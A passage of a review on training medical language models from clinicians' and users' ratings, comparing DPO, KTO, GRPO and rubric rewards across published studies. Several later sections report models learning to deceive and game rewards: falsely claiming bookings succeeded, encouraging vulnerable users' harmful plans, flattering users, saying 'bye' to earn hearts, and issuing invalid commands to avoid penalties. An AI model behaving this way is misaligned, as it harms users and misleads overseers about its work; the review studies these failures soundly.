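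The answer might be different for long medical records. In the oncology example, 200 hours would yield about 255 comparisons or 279 single ratings. Because these numbers are so close, single ratings would have to be nearly as informative as comparisons to be worth collecting.

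## Training studies that used clinicians' feedback

Several teams have trained medical models with help from clinicians, but usually after much more training on text and labels from other models. So if the final model is good, the clinicians' feedback may not be the reason.

### Three physicians and a note-writing model

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to write clinic notes from doctor-patient conversations. The model is long outdated, but the study is a clear example of DPO on physicians' choices.

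Before the physicians became involved, the team had trained the model on hospital discharge summaries and on notes written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The team had also run three rounds of DPO that always treated Gemini's note as the preferred response and the model's own note as the rejected one. Nobody labelled these pairs individually, but the team checked in each round that Gemini's notes were generally better. For the section on diagnosis and next steps, these rounds raised the overlap in wording between the model's notes and Gemini's from 0.31 to 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1.

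Three internal medicine physicians then worked with 147 scripted conversations. For each prompt, they read three notes from the current model, chose the best and the worst, and made small corrections to the best, such as fixing a factual error. The team trained the model on these choices with DPO, then repeated the process with new notes. Two of the three physicians said the notes were much better after the first round and contained fewer invented details. The labelling took more time than any other step in developing the model.

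Three other physicians later rated notes for 40 new conversations without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the trained model's notes acceptable or better in 90.4% of individual evaluations. The model's average scores were close to those of physician-written notes, though Gemini's notes scored highest on accuracy, completeness and readiness for use. But the three physicians saw no notes from the model as it was before the earlier physicians' feedback, so the only evidence of what that feedback added is the impression of the people who gave it.

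### Turning one label into a pair

In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on four kinds of clinical task. The team constructed the pairs that DPO needs from single labels, answer keys and the outputs of other models, so no clinician compared two responses.

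Each set of three results in the table is for the original model, the fine-tuned model and the model after DPO, in that order. The first three rows are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The exam results are percentages of correct answers, and the summaries are graded from 1 to 5.

| Task | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
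| Recognising urinary infections | Physicians' diagnosis | The other diagnosis | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Choosing who answers a patient's message | One physician's label | The other label | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Judging whether a message is urgent | One physician's label | The other label | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |
| Answering exam questions | Answer key | A random wrong option | 7, 28, 36 | 22, 33, 40 |
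| Summarising discharge notes | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.52 for the fine-tuned Mistral model in the second row, while its results section gives 0.58.)

A single judgement about a patient's message can produce a preference pair. A physician who marks a message as urgent has also ruled out "not urgent", so the label supplies both the preferred and the rejected answer without taking extra time. This works only when the possible answers are few and known in advance. If a patient presses thumbs up on the ibuprofen answer with the warning, her rating doesn't identify a worse answer to pair with it.

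One physician labelled all the messages, including 1,300 for training and 200 for the final test. DPO clearly improved both models' choice of who should reply, but it improved the judgement of urgency only for Llama 3. Because all the labels came from one physician, these scores measure how well a model reproduces that physician's practice. The summary grades are weaker evidence of clinical quality because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results.

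Savage and colleagues suggest that DPO helps with tasks that have no simple rule because the model learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. If so, the benefit may not depend on pairing. KTO also learns from wrong answers and could have used the same labels, but the study did not include it. DPO took roughly two to four times as much computing time as fine-tuning.

### Better scores, less convincing plans

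Hospital records contain another kind of single label, the treatment a physician chose. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, used 8,201 records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. An 8-billion-parameter medical model had to use a patient's history and test results to give the type of infertility, initial diagnosis, treatment method, drug protocol for stimulating the ovaries and starting dose. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning that accompanied the physicians' decisions in the training examples.

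After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, the team tried two more methods on 1,678 selected cases, weighted towards rare treatments and the model's mistakes. The first was DPO, with pairs built from the charted decisions and the model's own answers. The second was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model gives several answers to the same case, here five, and training favours those that score above the group's average. That average serves as a baseline for each prompt, which can't be calculated from a log with one answer per prompt. The score depended only on how well four of the final decisions matched the chart. For example, a dose within 25 units of the charted one earned full marks, and one within 50 units earned half.

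The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in 821 test cases. The last column gives the share of initial diagnoses that included at least one charted diagnosis.

| Training | Treatment method | Drug protocol | Initial diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.8 | 63.7 | 87.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 75.0 | 60.9 | 41.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 76.5 | 62.4 | 89.4 |

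DPO made the model's diagnoses much less accurate, and more training made other decisions worse too. After a second pass through the data, accuracy on the treatment method fell from 75% to 12%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation. Likelihood displacement may have contributed, since many of the model's answers had only one wrong field and so closely resembled the charted answer. Razin and colleagues found that DPO is most likely to go wrong on pairs of such similar answers, but the infertility study did not test this explanation.

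Two reproductive medicine specialists, both members of the research team, then reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had produced which answer. They rated the fine-tuned model slightly above the GRPO model for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and for the feasibility of treatment (4.21 against 4.09). Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference was much larger when the specialists had to choose the best of three answers. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 51% of the time, the GRPO model's 26%, and the physician's charted plan, with added reasoning, 23%.

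Liu and colleagues call this divergence an "alignment paradox". A plausible cause is that the reward covered only the final decisions, so GRPO training did not reward clear reasoning. But the evidence is weak both that GRPO improved accuracy and that specialists preferred the fine-tuned model. GRPO raised average accuracy on three of the decisions by less than half a point, and its 2.7-point gain on the treatment method was not significant after correction. In direct comparisons, one specialist favoured the fine-tuned model 77.5% of the time and the other only 54%. The specialists also flagged invented content slightly less often in the GRPO model's answers (15% against 18.5%). No specialist reviewed the DPO model's answers.

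The specialists' ratings were also almost unrelated to whether the decisions matched the chart. The fine-tuned model's plans averaged 4.23 for feasibility when they gave exactly the charted dose and 4.19 when they didn't. The specialists may have judged each plan as a whole, accepted reasonable doses that differed from the chart, or responded to clear writing. A model trained on these ratings would have learned very little about choosing the charted dose.

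### Learning from clinicians' edits

When a clinician edits a draft, the original and edited versions form a pair, so the clinician doesn't have to compare two responses. The edit also shows which parts of the draft needed correction, whereas a preference label applies to the whole response.

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) describes a way to train a model on users' edits. Software lines up the draft and the edited summary word by word to find what the user kept, deleted or added. The model is then trained on both texts, with one loss that makes chosen words more likely and another that makes unwanted words less likely. But this approach treats every edit as a good example, which is risky when clinicians know things that the model doesn't.

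Jeong and colleagues tested how much harm such edits can do. Three small open models used earlier notes in each patient's record to draft the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. No public collection of real clinician edits exists, so the researchers used GPT-5.5 to simulate them. It first changed the draft's medical content to match the summary a clinician had written, then changed the style to match. A panel of nurse practitioners checked 25 of the simulated edits and found them all reasonable.

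The team fine-tuned each model to imitate its edited drafts. The next table shows the effect on two measures. The first is a 0–1 score for how closely the medical terms in a model's summary match those in the clinician's summary, from which the team had removed unsupported statements. The second is a 1–5 score for accuracy against the patient's notes.

| Model | Match with clinician's summary, before and after | Accuracy against the notes, before and after |
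|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229, 0.359 | 2.32, 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253, 0.380 | 3.39, 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290, 0.363 | 2.92, 1.95 |

All three models wrote summaries that looked more like a clinician's but contained more statements that the record didn't support. An unsupported addition, like the kidney test in the ibuprofen example, teaches a model only that such summaries often report a result at that point, so it writes a made-up result for the next patient. A developer who checked only how closely the models' summaries matched clinicians' would think training had gone well.

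Jeong and colleagues undid the harmful edits before training. They used GPT-5.5 to split each revision into its smallest changes and label each one. In one version of the training data, they reversed the medical changes that the notes did not support. In a stricter version, they also reversed changes that reflected one clinician's personal habits, such as a liking for bullet points. For drafts by Gemma, the labels for supported and unsupported changes matched clinicians' judgements 78% of the time. The labels for personal habits were much less reliable, matching nurse practitioners' judgements on only 13 of 25 edits.

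Filtering preserved most of the improvement and largely prevented the loss of accuracy. Eight nurse practitioners confirmed this on a small scale by comparing summaries for ten hospital stays, with three of them judging each comparison. In eight of the ten cases, they found the original model's summary better supported by the notes than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on supported edits did better than the original in three cases and equally well in six. The model trained with the stricter filter did better than the original in five cases, equally well in one and worse in four. Ten cases are too few to show which filter is better.

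The simulated edits probably differ from those of a busy clinician. GPT-5.5 revised each draft to match a complete summary, whereas a busy doctor may correct one dangerous error and leave the rest, so an unchanged sentence would be weak evidence of quality. Some of the unsupported details may also have come from notes missing from the public dataset, which would make the problem look worse than it is.

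The study trained only on the edited texts. DPO could also use the drafts as rejected responses, but it would need the same filtering. If the edited summary contains a scan result that is in neither the notes nor the draft, DPO rewards the model for adding it.

### DPO and KTO on the same medical data

In *UltraMedical*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) directly compared paired and unpaired training on medical questions. They collected about 410,000 questions and instructions, and had several models answer about 100,000 of them. GPT-4 scored and ranked the answers. For each question, they used the highest-ranked answer as the preferred response and a random lower-ranked one as the rejected response. They then trained Llama 3 models with DPO on the pairs and with KTO on the same binary preference data.

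The table shows average accuracy on medical multiple-choice tests. "Mixed" means that the training data also included general questions.

| Model and data | Fine-tuning only | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medical | 75.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, mixed | 75.9 | 77.3 | 76.7 |
| 70 billion parameters, medical | 84.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| 70 billion parameters, mixed | 84.3 | 85.6 | 85.8 |

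DPO and KTO never differed by more than about half a point, so KTO lost little by ignoring which answers were paired. However, as in most of the general benchmarks, KTO's labels came from split pairs and a model's judgements, not from clinicians or patients. Both methods also improved on fine-tuning by at most 1.6 points, which left little room for a difference between them to show.

People with biomedical training corrected only the test set for reward models. They started with 1,000 pairs and kept 777 after removing faulty questions and pairs they could not agree on. Their preference differed from GPT-4's in 163 of the 777, about a fifth. Nobody corrected the training labels, which may contain errors at a similar rate. DPO and KTO would both have learned from those errors, so their similar scores don't show that either method matches experts' preferences.

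Other medical projects have also used a model instead of a clinician to choose the preferred response. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for LLM-based explainable TCM prescription recommendation with implicit preferences*, built preference pairs for prescriptions in traditional Chinese medicine. They trained a small model on clinical records and preferred whichever of the larger model's prescriptions was closer to the small model's. Practitioners reviewed the explanations that GPT-4o wrote for an earlier stage of training, but they did not choose between prescriptions.

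### Spreading physicians' time with explicit criteria

Physicians can also spend their time on criteria that a model then applies to many answers, as in ClinAlign. *ProMedical* did this for a dataset of about 50,000 examples. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a list of criteria for each question, following instructions and examples from medical experts. In each cycle, medical professionals corrected a batch of 500 lists, which then served as examples for the next cycle. By the end, 96.4% of the lists passed the experts' review. GPT-4.1 then judged whether answers met the criteria, and its judgments matched the experts' 93.2% of the time.

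The criteria fall into three groups. Main criteria cover accuracy and completeness, bonus criteria cover qualities such as empathy, and safety criteria cover dangerous advice and serious fabrications. Let S₁ be the weighted share of main criteria that an answer meets, S₂ the number of bonus criteria it meets and S₃ the number of safety criteria it breaks. Its reward is

reward = min(S₁ + α · S₂, 1 + β) − λ · S₃

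where α sets the value of a bonus, β limits how much bonuses can add to a perfect main score, and λ is at least 1 + β. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.2 and λ is 1.2. An ibuprofen answer that meets 80% of the main criteria and one bonus criterion, and breaks no safety rule, earns 0.9. An answer that tells the patient to go ahead can earn at most 1.2 before the penalty and therefore at most 0 after it. However warm or complete it is, it can't beat a safe answer. A single overall preference label gives no such guarantee, because a judge may forgive a dangerous sentence in an otherwise excellent answer.

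To avoid calling GPT-4.1 throughout training, the team trained a smaller reward model to judge answers one criterion at a time. A pair of answers with ten applicable criteria provides ten training examples instead of one. The team then used this reward model to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO. *ProMedical* reports gains of 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety compliance on its own benchmark, where licensed physicians had checked all 795 cases. The trained model also did better on HealthBench than versions trained on UltraMedical's preferences or with another method for writing criteria. The HealthBench result is the more independent evidence, because the criteria in *ProMedical*'s own benchmark came from the same process as the training criteria.

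The reward model still missed about 13% of the safety violations in the benchmark. A model trained with it can learn to give the dangerous answers it misses, because they receive no penalty. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) compared its reward model with a consensus of clinicians on 521 pairs of responses. Where both had a preference, they agreed on which response was clearer in all 152 cases, but on which was more accurate and complete in only 147 of 205 cases (72%). Training with that reward model would therefore improve style more reliably than medical content.

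A model can use criteria based on expert knowledge to score single responses, which reduces the need for pairwise comparisons. But learning from a model's scores for many newly generated answers is quite different from learning from the one rating a patient or physician happened to leave.

### The missing test of natural ratings

No published study appears to have trained a medical language model on ratings that clinicians or patients gave to single responses in ordinary use. The main claim for healthcare, that such ratings can replace expert comparisons, is therefore largely untested. UltraMedical tested an unpaired method without ratings from ordinary use, and the studies that used clinicians' judgements relied on other methods.

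*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that could collect suitable data. A clinician can approve a single answer about clinical trials or correct a value in it. The system keeps approved answers as examples for later questions, and turns corrections into short programs that it tests before reusing. However, the experiment used reference answers to 299 questions instead of clinicians' corrections, so the feedback was consistent and free of the mistakes and disagreements of real users.

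Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) came closer to patients' own views in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*. They surveyed 335 people who had experienced mental health problems about what they valued in a therapist, and 62.7% put empathy first. They turned the answers into personas, using 100 for training and 50 for tests in which a language model judged responses on the personas' behalf. The people surveyed had ranked qualities of care rather than rating replies they had received.

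When the team used DPO to train a model for empathy alone, the model won 93.6% of comparisons on empathy but only 47.8% on safety. A model trained with a version of DPO that balanced the two won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. A service that trained only on clients' thumbs up could face the same conflict if clients mostly reward empathy.

In a blind comparison of replies, clinicians preferred a model trained on six qualities to the original model. But their agreement with one another was only slightly above chance, with a kappa of 0.18 on safety and 0.05 on overall preference. In therapy, even paired comparisons by experts may require many raters to give a reliable signal.

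## Training on users' ratings, in simulation and in live services

Several companies have trained models on the reactions users leave in ordinary use, and one research team has simulated what happens when a developer does this repeatedly. Neither kind of work involved patients, but both give a clinic some idea of what to expect.

### Repeated training on simulated users

Most of the experiments described so far trained a model once, on fixed data. A live service can train repeatedly, as users talk to each updated model and leave more ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this loop with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with simulated users, and another language model scored each conversation from the user's point of view. The top sixteenth of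 conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, according to the team's own summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*. The team then trained the model on these labels with KTO and started the next round with the updated model.

The researchers used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
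|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

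The original model had gone through safety training and behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

Any user who cannot see the error will be pleased to hear that the ticket is booked, so the booking result doesn't depend on gullible users. Patients could likewise give a thumbs up to a clinic's chatbot that tells them it has sent their prescription renewals to the pharmacy, whether or not the requests went through.

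### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this especially unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hearing a difficult truth, so they made most of the simulated therapy users independent. Only a minority, who were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to do harmful things.

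Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave other users appropriate advice. Vulnerable users received about as much harmful advice when they were rare as when they were common. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs* suggests that the number of vulnerable users matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris from a small fraction of its training text. A 2% share of a million rated conversations would still give the model 20,000 examples to learn from.

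This kind of targeting depends on what the model knows about the person giving the rating. A model can learn a great deal about a counselling client from her messages, but almost nothing about a paid annotator who judges someone else's conversation. Williams and colleagues point out that a model trained on annotators' ratings can therefore exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share. Expert comparisons usually have this advantage over clients' ratings because the judge is not the client, so an expert who rated single responses would provide the same protection.

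Scores on standard safety tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language often changed little after training, even when all users were vulnerable. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

### Why the safeguards fell short

The team first tried mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training. This reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. But the model's benchmark scores improved, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

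It worked better to filter the training data, using GPT-4o mini before each update to remove conversations in which it classified the chatbot's behaviour as harmful. The researchers tried basing the classification on a general instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in another version they relabelled the removed conversations as thumbs down. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filtered model stopped making false claims about tickets but became better at discouraging users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

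In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed many subtle cases. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. If users consistently rate slightly more indulgent answers higher, training can make the model more indulgent than any answer in the data. A clinic that asks physicians to remove dangerous answers from the liked ones would therefore reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

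Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers asked trained models to reason before answering, the models usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

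Williams and colleagues wrote different rating instructions for vulnerable and independent simulated users, so the experiment shows what KTO does when such users exist, but not how many there are. In three of the four settings, the simulated user was the same small model as the chatbot. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic, because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly.

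Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. They consider this plausible because people like validation, rate answers before seeing the consequences and often can't see what a chatbot has done. A few may also reward bad behaviour on purpose. They also cite a study with real annotators in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead people in lower-stakes tasks.

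That reply is convincing that the harm can happen, but less so about how quickly or often it would. The simulation scored every conversation and kept only the most extreme scores, which gave KTO unusually clean labels. Apart from the added safety data, the user's approval was the model's only reward. Real ratings are much scarcer. If users react to one message in a thousand, a million messages bring 1,000 reactions, about 20 of them from a vulnerable 2% of users. A single clinic might never collect enough reactions to teach a model whom to target, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would.

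### Love reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its general assistant to earn "Love" reactions, heart emoji that users can attach to a response, and tested the approach on real users. Meta chose hearts partly because hearts predicted which new users would still be active in their second week. A 10-point increase in a user's share of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

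Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The team assembled a million examples, oversampling hearts to make up 10% of them, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict whether a response would receive one. The team counted every response without a heart as negative, although most users had not reacted at all. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when the versions went live.

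Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
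| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are large relative to the baseline, but they amount to few extra hearts. Hearts per million prompts rose from about 1,000 to about 1,100 with the lower weight and 1,280 with the higher one. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 19%, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because the calculation assumes that prompts are independent, although one person may send many. The 28% gain is much less likely to be due to chance.

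Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. A drop of 0.07 means that a judge would prefer the original model's answer about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 means about 56%. This conversion is rough because it uses average scores, but it suggests that the version with the higher weight became noticeably less helpful but not useless.

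The rise in "bye" is a clear case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without giving better answers. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the higher weight began repeatedly saying goodbye to users who had typed gibberish or "ok". Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

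That last change would matter in counselling, where much of the work is asking questions. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user says that their day is going badly. A response that ended with reassurance and a list of resources scored higher than a similar one that ended by asking what was on the user's mind. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so such reactions may have the most influence on the services closest to counselling.

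The study used hearts alongside annotators' preference pairs, which trained both the helpfulness and safety reward models. Users seldom reward a refusal with a heart, even when refusing is right, so the team relied on the safety model to counteract this bias. The heart model was also poor at telling true statements from false ones. The two models trained on pairs were the only parts of the reward that could correct for either weakness.

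The team compared paired and unpaired training in a small side experiment. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one random response from each pair, and trained a reward model on the resulting likes and dislikes. It ranked responses only about 3% less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. But the likes and dislikes came from split pairs, as in most of the benchmark experiments, not from live users.

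### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI also used ratings as one reward among several, with a worse result. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

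The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that its combined changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

This does not show that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and added fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It has not published a comparison of versions with and without the added ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the restored earlier version had a similar problem, so the sycophancy did not begin with this update.

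The episode is more informative about testing. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. Four employees gave a similar account in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which adds that users were more likely to return daily to the version that became the update. A trial that measures how pleased users are will tend to approve a model that has learned to please people.

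OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if it meant asking people later whether the advice had worked, but counting how often they come back would not be enough, since the sycophantic version did well on that measure. Meta's choice of hearts has the same weakness, because people may return to a chatbot that flatters them.

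### Clicks on a phone assistant

KTO itself has been tested live on Xiaobu, the assistant on OPPO's phones, which has more than 150 million monthly users. After answering a question, Xiaobu suggests a few things the user might ask next. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ToolRec*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write these suggestions. A set counted as liked if the user tapped any suggestion in it and disliked if the user tapped none. DPO was impractical because users do not see two competing sets at the same point in a conversation.

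Some people tap suggestions all the time and others hardly ever do, so the same tap means different things. ToolRec adjusts for this much as a developer might correct for strict and lenient raters:

weight of a liked set = 1 − 0.25 · tanh((u − 0.07) / s)

weight of a disliked set = 1 + 0.25 · tanh((u − 0.07) / s)

Here u is the user's usual click rate, s measures how much that rate varies between users, and tanh is a function that stays between −1 and 1. A tap counts for more if the user rarely taps, and an ignored set counts for more if the user taps often. The adjustment never exceeds 25%.

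A second weight favors the suggestions OPPO wants to promote, so the model doesn't learn from users' choices alone. Suggestions that operate the phone, such as "free up space", count up to 2.25 times as much when users tap them and not at all when users ignore them.

The table gives the results of a one-week test in April 2026, in which each model served 5% of the traffic. Another language model judged whether the suggestions were relevant to the conversation.

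| Model | Click rate, all users | Frequent clickers | Rare clickers | Relevant suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.95% | 83.3% | 9.39% | 97.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.98% | 83.2% | 9.38% | 95.9% |
| KTO, unweighted | 31.67% | 84.2% | 9.04% | 95.6% |
| ToolRec | 31.98% | 83.6% | 9.45% | 95.7% |

Unweighted KTO raised the overall click rate but lowered it among people who rarely click. With the original model, frequent clickers produced about 17 times as many clicks as rare clickers, so most of the positive examples probably reflected frequent clickers' tastes. ToolRec's weights eliminated the drop among rare clickers. The changes are small, but they show that learning mainly from people who respond can make a model worse for people who rarely do.

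Relevance fell by 1.2 to 1.5 points in all three trained models. Each figure comes from only 1,000 samples, so any one of these drops could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that the original model stayed closer to the conversation, while the trained models learned to favour whatever people like to tap.

Phone suggestions are an easy case for learning from reactions, because a user who taps "clean the speaker" finds out at once whether it was useful. But *InitGen* (2026), which describes a related system for the same assistant with daily updates, notes that clicks exist only for suggestions that survive filtering and ranking. Similarly, a clinic's log contains no ratings of answers its chatbot never gave.

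### Exploiting the way a service records reactions

Programmers who use coding assistants also find out fairly quickly whether a suggestion works. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, though Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

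Training also exposed two gaps in the reward. At first, the developers discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The developers fixed this by changing the reward after they noticed that the model was making fewer edits.

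A clinic could create a similar gap by training only on rated answers. Vague advice to see a doctor might neither please nor annoy patients, so few would rate it. If the clinic drops unrated answers, as KTO's data format requires, training doesn't penalize such advice. Counting a missing rating as disapproval, as Meta did, closes this gap but treats thousands of useful answers as failures.

### What users write after a bad answer

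Many users never press a rating button but say in their next message what was wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines such reactions in two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. In later turns, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback. Complaints and rephrased requests were common, and praise was rare.

Some of the praise was also a poor guide to quality. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In LMSYS, many of the praised responses went to users who were trying to get the chatbot to break its safety rules and thanked it when it did. Patients would presumably do this less often, since LMSYS attracts people who want to test models, but a patient who wants more sleeping pills has a similar reason to reward the wrong answer.

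The researchers then used KTO to train two older 7-billion-parameter models on the praised and criticised responses. MT-Bench contains short questions written by researchers, and WildBench contains harder questions from real users.

| Model and training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, original | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Vicuna, KTO on LMSYS | 6.09 | 21.3 |
| Vicuna, KTO on WildChat | 6.15 | 24.3 |
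| Mistral, original | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Mistral, KTO on LMSYS | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| Mistral, KTO on WildChat | 5.08 | 11.7 |

KTO helped the weaker model, especially with the WildChat data, but not the stronger one. Labelling errors may explain the lack of improvement as much as the users' feedback does, because GPT-4o mini had to guess which messages contained feedback, a step that a thumbs-up button makes unnecessary. In conversations that the researchers had labelled in full, only 61% of the messages it picked out were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback.

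Written complaints contain information that a rating button cannot record. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's comment. On complaints from real conversations, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the comment and 70% without it. A small model fixed it 53% of the time with the comment and 26% without it.

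They also found a reason earlier studies may have undervalued such comments. They selected the real conversations in which only the revision that used the comment had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model to choose the better revision. It chose the corrected one in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. These figures are uncertain because another model judged whether the problem was fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with human ones (kappa 0.24). On artificial errors, where the right correction was known, agreement was much better (0.81), and comments still helped.

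Of the real complaints, 48% applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest concerned personal wishes, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on a thumbs down in that case would make the original recipe less likely for everyone. In a clinic, a complaint that an answer ignored the patient's kidney disease might mean that the chatbot should ask everyone about kidney disease, or only that this patient forgot to mention it.

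Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions but did not train a model on them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from training on users' written replies, but it used a fixed dataset. It predicts larger gains from a continually updated service but does not test this.

### Who leaves a rating

The people who press a button are rarely a random sample. Suppose that pleased patients press thumbs up with probability a and displeased patients press thumbs down with probability b. Then, on average,

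thumbs up / thumbs down = (pleased patients / displeased patients) · (a / b)

Suppose 1,000 patients receive an answer and 600 are pleased. If 2% of pleased patients and 6% of displeased ones press a button, the clinic records 12 thumbs up and 24 thumbs down. Another answer pleases 700 of 1,000 patients and, at the same rates, gets 14 thumbs up and 18 thumbs down. The better answer still has the better ratings, but KTO with equal weights would make both answers less likely, even though each pleased most patients.

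A developer who knew that a / b was one-third could give each thumbs up three times the weight of a thumbs down. To estimate that ratio, the developer would have to ask a random sample of patients for their opinion, including those who would not normally give one. This would still cost money, but far less than an expert comparison for every answer.

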